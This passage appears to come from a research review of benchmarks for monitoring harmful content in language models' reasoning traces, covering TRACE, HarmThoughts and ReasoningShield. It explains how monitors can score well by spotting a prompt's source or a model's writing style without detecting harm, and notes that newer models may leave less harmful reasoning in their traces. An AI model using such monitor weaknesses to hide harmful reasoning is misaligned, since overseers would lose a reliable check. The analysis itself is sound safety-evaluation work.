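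*HarmThoughts* also includes only traces on which all three labelling models agreed. Agreement tends to be higher on clear cases, so the dataset probably contains fewer borderline traces than an operator would see.

TRACE may underrepresent long traces, in which harmful passages are hardest to find. Wu and colleagues removed 37% of their 7,972 triples because the trace or the answer was missing. They had limited each model's output to 6,000 tokens, and a model still reasoning at that limit could not have written an answer. The limit may therefore have caused many of the removals.

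### Recognising the source instead of the harm

TRACE took its unsafe prompts from S-Eval and its safe ones from WildChat. Prompts from the two sources often look different because many S-Eval prompts contain jailbreak templates, while WildChat consists of real conversations. A monitor that receives the prompt with the trace could do well just by telling the sources apart.

The published proportions give a rough estimate of how well a monitor would score if it flagged every trace that follows an S-Eval prompt. About 57% of prompts and 46% of traces are unsafe. The estimate assumes that the prompt figure also holds for the 5,000 triples and that every unsafe trace follows an S-Eval prompt. Out of 1,000 traces, the monitor would flag 570, including all 460 unsafe ones, which gives a precision of 81%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 89%. The best of the 18 guard models had an F1 of 84%.

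This does not show that any of the 18 models used the shortcut. YuFeng-XGuard missed 14% of unsafe traces, while a monitor that only recognised S-Eval would have missed none under these assumptions. The risk is greater for classifiers trained on TRACE or its sources. One of the 18, Octopus, which had the third-highest score on traces, was trained on 200,000 examples from S-Eval, so its training data may include some of the test prompts.

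One test for the shortcut is to give the monitor only the prompt. If it predicts the trace's label almost as well as it does when it also sees the trace, the trace adds little to its predictions. A second test is to measure false alarms only on safe traces that follow S-Eval prompts. A monitor that relied only on recognising the source would wrongly flag all of these traces.

A stricter test would use pairs of traces for the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and count how often the monitor gives the unsafe one a higher score. A monitor that used only the prompt would do no better than guessing, just as it would after the within-question shuffle. TRACE has up to four traces per prompt, so it probably contains many such pairs. However, the unsafe trace will often come from a model edited to stop refusing, and a classifier might recognise that model's style. Sampling several traces per prompt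 from the same model would remove this clue.

A classifier trained on the data from Chacón Menke and colleagues could also learn to flag a hesitant writing style and appear to detect harm. Two older DeepSeek models wrote 57% of the sentences but account for 84% of the labels for detailing a harmful method and 89% of the labels for expressing uncertainty. This may help explain why uncertainty in the reasoning was associated with more harmful answers (d = 0.88), even though hesitating is not harmful.

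A monitor is less able to score well on ReasoningShield's test set just by recognising a trace's source, because the main sources each supply both safe and unsafe traces. The unsafe share ranges from 38% for BeaverTails to 56% for AIR-Bench. Li and colleagues also report a separate score for each source, and recognising the source cannot help a monitor tell safe traces from unsafe ones within it. TruthfulQA is the exception, with 186 safe traces out of 200, but the source-by-source results leave it out.

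### Discussing harm, enabling it and intending it

A single "harmful" label can cover both a trace that discusses a harmful subject without giving usable help and a trace that gives usable help even though the model aims only to answer the question. The benchmarks combine these cases differently.

ReasoningShield's definitions are strict. Its instructions count objective facts as safe only if nobody could repurpose them for harm, which would exclude much ordinary knowledge. In one published example, a user asks why Americans are so hateful towards Mexicans and people from the Middle East. The trace covers immigration history, economic anxiety, media stereotypes and the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, and ends by recommending education and inclusive policies. ReasoningShield-3B's output includes the comment that this "aligns well with security regulations" but labels the trace potentially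 harmful, and Li and colleagues present this label as correct.

In another case reported as a success, a user asks what the worst thing to say to a child is. The trace lists insults and statements of rejection and explains the damage each can do, and ReasoningShield-3B labels it harmful. The list could help an abusive parent, but it could also help a worried parent avoid those mistakes, so an operator of a parenting service might count this label as a false alarm.

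The decision to count potentially harmful traces as unsafe has a large effect on scores. Under the benchmark's main rule, a monitor that flagged all 628 harmful traces in the test set and nothing else would miss the 334 potentially harmful ones, for a recall of 65% and an F1 of 79%. GPT-4o's F1 was 76% on the open-weight models' traces with the standard prompt, which did not explain the three levels. Some of its apparent misses may therefore come from a different definition of harm. The rule can't explain all of Llama Guard 4's shortfall, because that model's F1 on the same traces was only 56%.

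Li and colleagues also tested ReasoningShield-3B on two sets of ordinary answers that other teams had labelled safe or unsafe. They counted its "potentially harmful" verdicts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in permissive mode.

| Test set | Mode | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Strict | 82.1% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| BeaverTails | Permissive | 90.8% | 65.9% | 76.4% |
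| WildGuard | Strict | 83.0% | 88.0% | 85.4% |
| WildGuard | Permissive | 96.4% | 72.0% | 82.4% |

These percentages imply that the model gave its middle label to about 101 of the 600 answers. The other teams labeled 57 of those unsafe and 44 safe. The middle label is therefore a reasonable cue for further review but a poor basis for blocking an answer automatically.

Sentence labels could separate discussion from assistance, but *HarmThoughts* does so less clearly than the scheme by Chacón Menke and colleagues.

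| What the model writes | *HarmThoughts* | Chacón Menke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for what to cover next | Task decomposition (harmful) | Plan immediate reasoning step (ordinary reasoning) |
| A relevant fact | Domain knowledge elicitation (harmful) | State fact or knowledge (ordinary reasoning) |
| A correction to one of its own facts | Harmful verification (harmful) | Self-correct information or detail (ordinary reasoning) |
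| Instructions for a harmful method | Domain knowledge elicitation (harmful) | Detail harmful method or information (harmful compliance) |

The three *HarmThoughts* labels in this table cover 56% of the dataset's sentences, and none has a harmless equivalent. This makes some sense in a dataset of harmful traces, where planning and fact-checking can both advance a harmful task. But a classifier trained on these labels has no suitable label for planning or fact-checking in a harmless trace, such as one about baking bread.

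Harmful verification is the clearest example of a label that can apply to harmless text. Its definition covers the model checking whether its claims are accurate, "independent of whether the content is safe". In one trace, a user asks about infecting someone with a sexually transmitted disease without their knowledge, and the model mostly discusses testing, condoms, vaccines and stigma. Its question about how common undiagnosed infections are is labelled harmful verification, and its remark that poor access to healthcare can keep people from getting tested is labelled domain knowledge elicitation. People settled both labels, so they result from the labelling scheme rather than from mistakes by Claude.

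The share of harmful sentences can be misleading for the same reason. In a trace about getting photos off a stolen phone, 32 of the 50 sentences are labeled harmful, including one about how a method would probably fail because Wi-Fi networks are secure. The model repeatedly writes that it does not know how to do the task, and it ends by recommending that the user get the owner's permission.

Chacón Menke and colleagues also have a label for intending harmful compliance. It marks a model's decision to go along with a user's request rather than an aim of its own, and it accounts for only 168 of their 66,620 labels.

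### Models and harms outside the data

Most of the labelled traces come from small open-weight models, and even the four commercial models in ReasoningShield's test set are now old. Newer models may phrase harmful reasoning differently or write less of it down.

Most of the harm in these datasets is help with a user's harmful request. Li and colleagues say their work does not cover tool misuse or models that pursue the wrong goals, and that these would need different categories and tests.

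TRACE covers only English and Chinese. All 18 guard models had a higher F1 on traces written in response to Chinese prompts. This could be because those traces are easier to classify or because a larger share of them are unsafe.

### What the labels are good for

Despite these problems, people can apply the 16 definitions in *HarmThoughts* fairly consistently. Its annotators agreed on roughly 80% of sentences, whereas random labelling would match on only about a fifth. This consistency means that a classifier has something definite to learn, though it does not show that "harmful verification" is a good name for a category.

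Coarse labels are enough for some decisions. An operator who only needs to choose which traces to send to a second monitor can tolerate mistakes about exactly how harmful a trace is. Combining the 16 labels of *HarmThoughts* into "harmful" and "safe" also makes it much easier to label sentences automatically, raising the macro-F1 of linear probes from about 0.5 to over 0.85.

Claude's sentence labels are also broadly consistent with ReasoningShield's trace labels. Claude found at least one sentence that carried out the harmful task in 1,006 of the 1,018 traces. The agreement would be stronger evidence if Claude had also labelled safe traces and found few such sentences there.

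Sentence labels are useful mainly because they show a reviewer where to look. A trace-level label can't distinguish a trace that is harmful throughout from one with a single dangerous passage. In seven cases, two models received the same request, and ReasoningShield labeled one trace harmful and the other only potentially harmful. In two of those cases, the trace with the milder label had the larger share of harmful sentences (62.5% compared with 41.7% in one pair), which shows that the two kinds of label measure different things. *HarmThoughts* presents this as evidence that safe outputs can mask unsafe reasoning, but both labels describe traces rather than answers, and neither label is "safe". A larger share of harmful sentences also does not necessarily mean greater danger.

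### A more informative test

A better benchmark would combine requests designed to provoke harm with a large sample of ordinary use. Several current models, including some not used to produce the training data, would each write many traces for every request. This would produce safe and unsafe traces for the same request by the same model, so a monitor could not succeed by recognising the topic, the source of the request or a model's style. Each harmful request would have a harmless counterpart on the same subject. JailbreakBench already does this for prompts, with 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on matching themes.

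People would answer separate questions about each trace: whether it discusses a harmful subject, whether it contains usable detail, and whether the model decides to help. An operator worried about users reading the trace could then score monitors on usable detail. An operator trying to stop harmful answers could combine the label for the decision to help with a separate label for the answer. Traces from agents that use tools would need their own questions about unauthorised actions and concealed aims.

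The benchmark would publish every annotator's labels, including those for traces with no majority label. Researchers could then check whether a monitor agrees with each annotator as often as the annotators agree with one another. In ReasoningShield's test set, for example, two annotators chose the same level about 86% of the time, so a monitor's agreement with each annotator would be compared to that rate.

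The sample of ordinary traces has to be large because useful false positive rates are low. If a monitor flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen harmless traces, its operator can be about 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. With 300 traces, the same result would rule out only rates above 1%. People would need to read only the flagged traces, because almost every trace from ordinary use is harmless.
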